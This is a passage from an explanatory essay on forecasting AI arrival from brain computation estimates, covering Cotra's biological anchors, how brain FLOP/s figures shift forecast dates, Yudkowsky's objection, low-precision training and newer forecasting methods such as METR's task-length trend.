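A brain-sized model needs computation for training as well as for running. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, drew on his analysis in a 2020 forecast of transformative AI, or AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to train a general intelligence, and proposed six hypotheses, or "biological anchors", for that amount. The smallest is the computation one brain performs while growing up, and the largest is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved.

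For the anchors based on a human brain, the basic calculation is:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms. She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low. Her median date was 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

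The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs while growing up, which takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, according to the French AI safety centre CeSIA. Her median is 10,000 times higher than the brain figure because machines people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power also spans a factor of 10,000.

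Developers can now far exceed the unadjusted lifetime total of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a cluster like Colossus would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, about 350 times that total. It would take about eight years to reach 10²⁸ FLOP.

### How far the brain figure moves the date

A tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s raises the lifetime requirement tenfold. If the computation in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly its pace since 2010, this delays the date they reach the requirement by log 10 / log 4.5, or about 1.5 years. Spending can't rise that fast forever, so the table also gives the delay if growth slows to twofold a year. The delay is the same whether one starts from 10²⁴ or multiplies it by 10,000, as Cotra did.

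| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Bare lifetime total, FLOP | Shift at 4.5-fold growth | Shift at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 3.1 years earlier | 6.6 years earlier |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | none | none |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ | 1.5 years later | 3.3 years later |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3.1 years later | 6.6 years later |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁸ (branch ELM) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.9 years later | 10.6 years later |
| 2 × 10²¹ (seven-layer network) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 9.6 years later | 20.9 years later |

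The effect can be larger for other anchors. If a model that performs ten times as many FLOP/s also has ten times as many parameters and needs nearly ten times as much training data, the compute required to train it rises almost a hundredfold. Growth at the faster rate would take about three years to cover that increase.

Assumptions about algorithms matter at least as much as the brain estimate. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the lifetime requirement every 3.5 years until it had fallen about a hundredfold. OpenAI researchers had found a much faster rate in image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months. Over 20 years, halving every 3.5 years reduces the requirement by a factor of about 50, and halving every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000. Switching from one rate to the other therefore has the same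 effect as changing the brain estimate about 600-fold.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that machines will use computation differently from brains, so the amount a brain uses is almost no help in predicting how much machines will need. He compared the method to using the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, to predict that AI will arrive in the year that computers consume the same amount, which nobody would expect. He added that the necessary algorithms may not exist yet, and that the computation they will take can't be estimated from biology.

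Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he found the anchors most useful for setting a loose upper bound, because developers will probably have succeeded by the time they can afford to train very large models by brute force, even if a cleverer method works sooner. Cotra's six anchors also span many orders of magnitude, so her forecast did not depend on machines matching the brain's efficiency.

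If Yudkowsky is right, the forecast does not depend on whether modeling dendrites takes 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. On Karnofsky's reading, a higher figure moves the upper bound on AI's arrival date later, but does not show that AI will take that long.

### What current AI systems add

Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for modelling synapses. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), doing most of the multiplications in a less precise 4-bit format. They kept some sensitive layers at 16 bits, gave each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, and added up the products at higher precision. The model scored 62.58 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for a version trained in 8 bits.

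A large network can learn well even though most of its individual multiplications are imprecise, which fits Sarpeshkar's view that low precision is efficient. But rounding can erase small changes in a simulated neuron's voltage, a problem that a language model doesn't have. Suppose a program stores the voltage in whole steps, and the voltage is 10 steps above rest and fades with a time constant of 25 milliseconds. In one millisecond it should fall by 0.4 of a step, but if the program rounds to the nearest step each millisecond, the voltage returns to 10 every time and never fades. The program has to store the voltage more finely than the neuron's own noise would suggest, or round up or down at random with probabilities that make the average correct.

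Lower precision also saves energy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists peak figures for an NVIDIA B200 chip of about 4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits and 4 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. It estimates 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ for the brain by dividing an assumed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by 20 watts. Using the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, would give the brain 5 × 10¹¹, which is below the chip's figure at either precision. The comparison, like Sarpeshkar's figure for energy per operation, depends on what one counts as an operation.

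The computing power needed to run a current model gives another point of comparison. Developers of the strongest models don't publish parameter counts, so this estimate uses assumed values. A language model performs about two FLOPs per token for each parameter it uses. With 100 billion parameters in use and 50 tokens per second, it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s. With a trillion parameters and 100 tokens per second, it needs 2 × 10¹⁴. Both figures are below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, although such models can do a great deal of skilled intellectual work.

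This suggests that much of that work takes less computation than the middle of Carlsmith's range for a brain. A brain may still need more than the model does, because it also controls a body, processes continuous vision and keeps learning, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed as it runs. The model's FLOP/s also depend on the speed its operator chooses, and doubling that speed doubles the figure without making the model more capable.

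### What forecasts use now

In 2020, few AI systems could do a professional's work, so the brain was one of the only reference points forecasters had, but they now have better ones. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, going from a day's work to a month's takes about two and a half years. This extrapolation does not use the brain's FLOP/s. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on the trend in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025, and in the revised model his group released that December.

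Brain estimates are still used in some models of what happens as AI takes over more of the economy. Tom Davidson, for example, based the training requirement in his 2023 model of how fast AI might take off largely on Cotra's anchors. Brain estimates are also used to calculate how many minds the world's computers could support. A tenfold change in the brain estimate changes that number tenfold, but it moves the date from Cotra's lifetime anchor by only a year or two.

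Sharma uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and attributes much of the spread to whether one counts only spikes crossing synapses or also the processing in dendrites. On these figures, the computing capacity available for AI in 2024 equalled between 10⁵ and 10⁷ brains. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is less affected by this uncertainty. He projects the supply of AI chips and converts it into a number of minds, but he also separately estimates demand based on how people might use AI companions, assistants and workers. He expects hundreds of millions of digital minds to be possible by the early 2030s, and thinks demand is more likely than computing power to limit their number.
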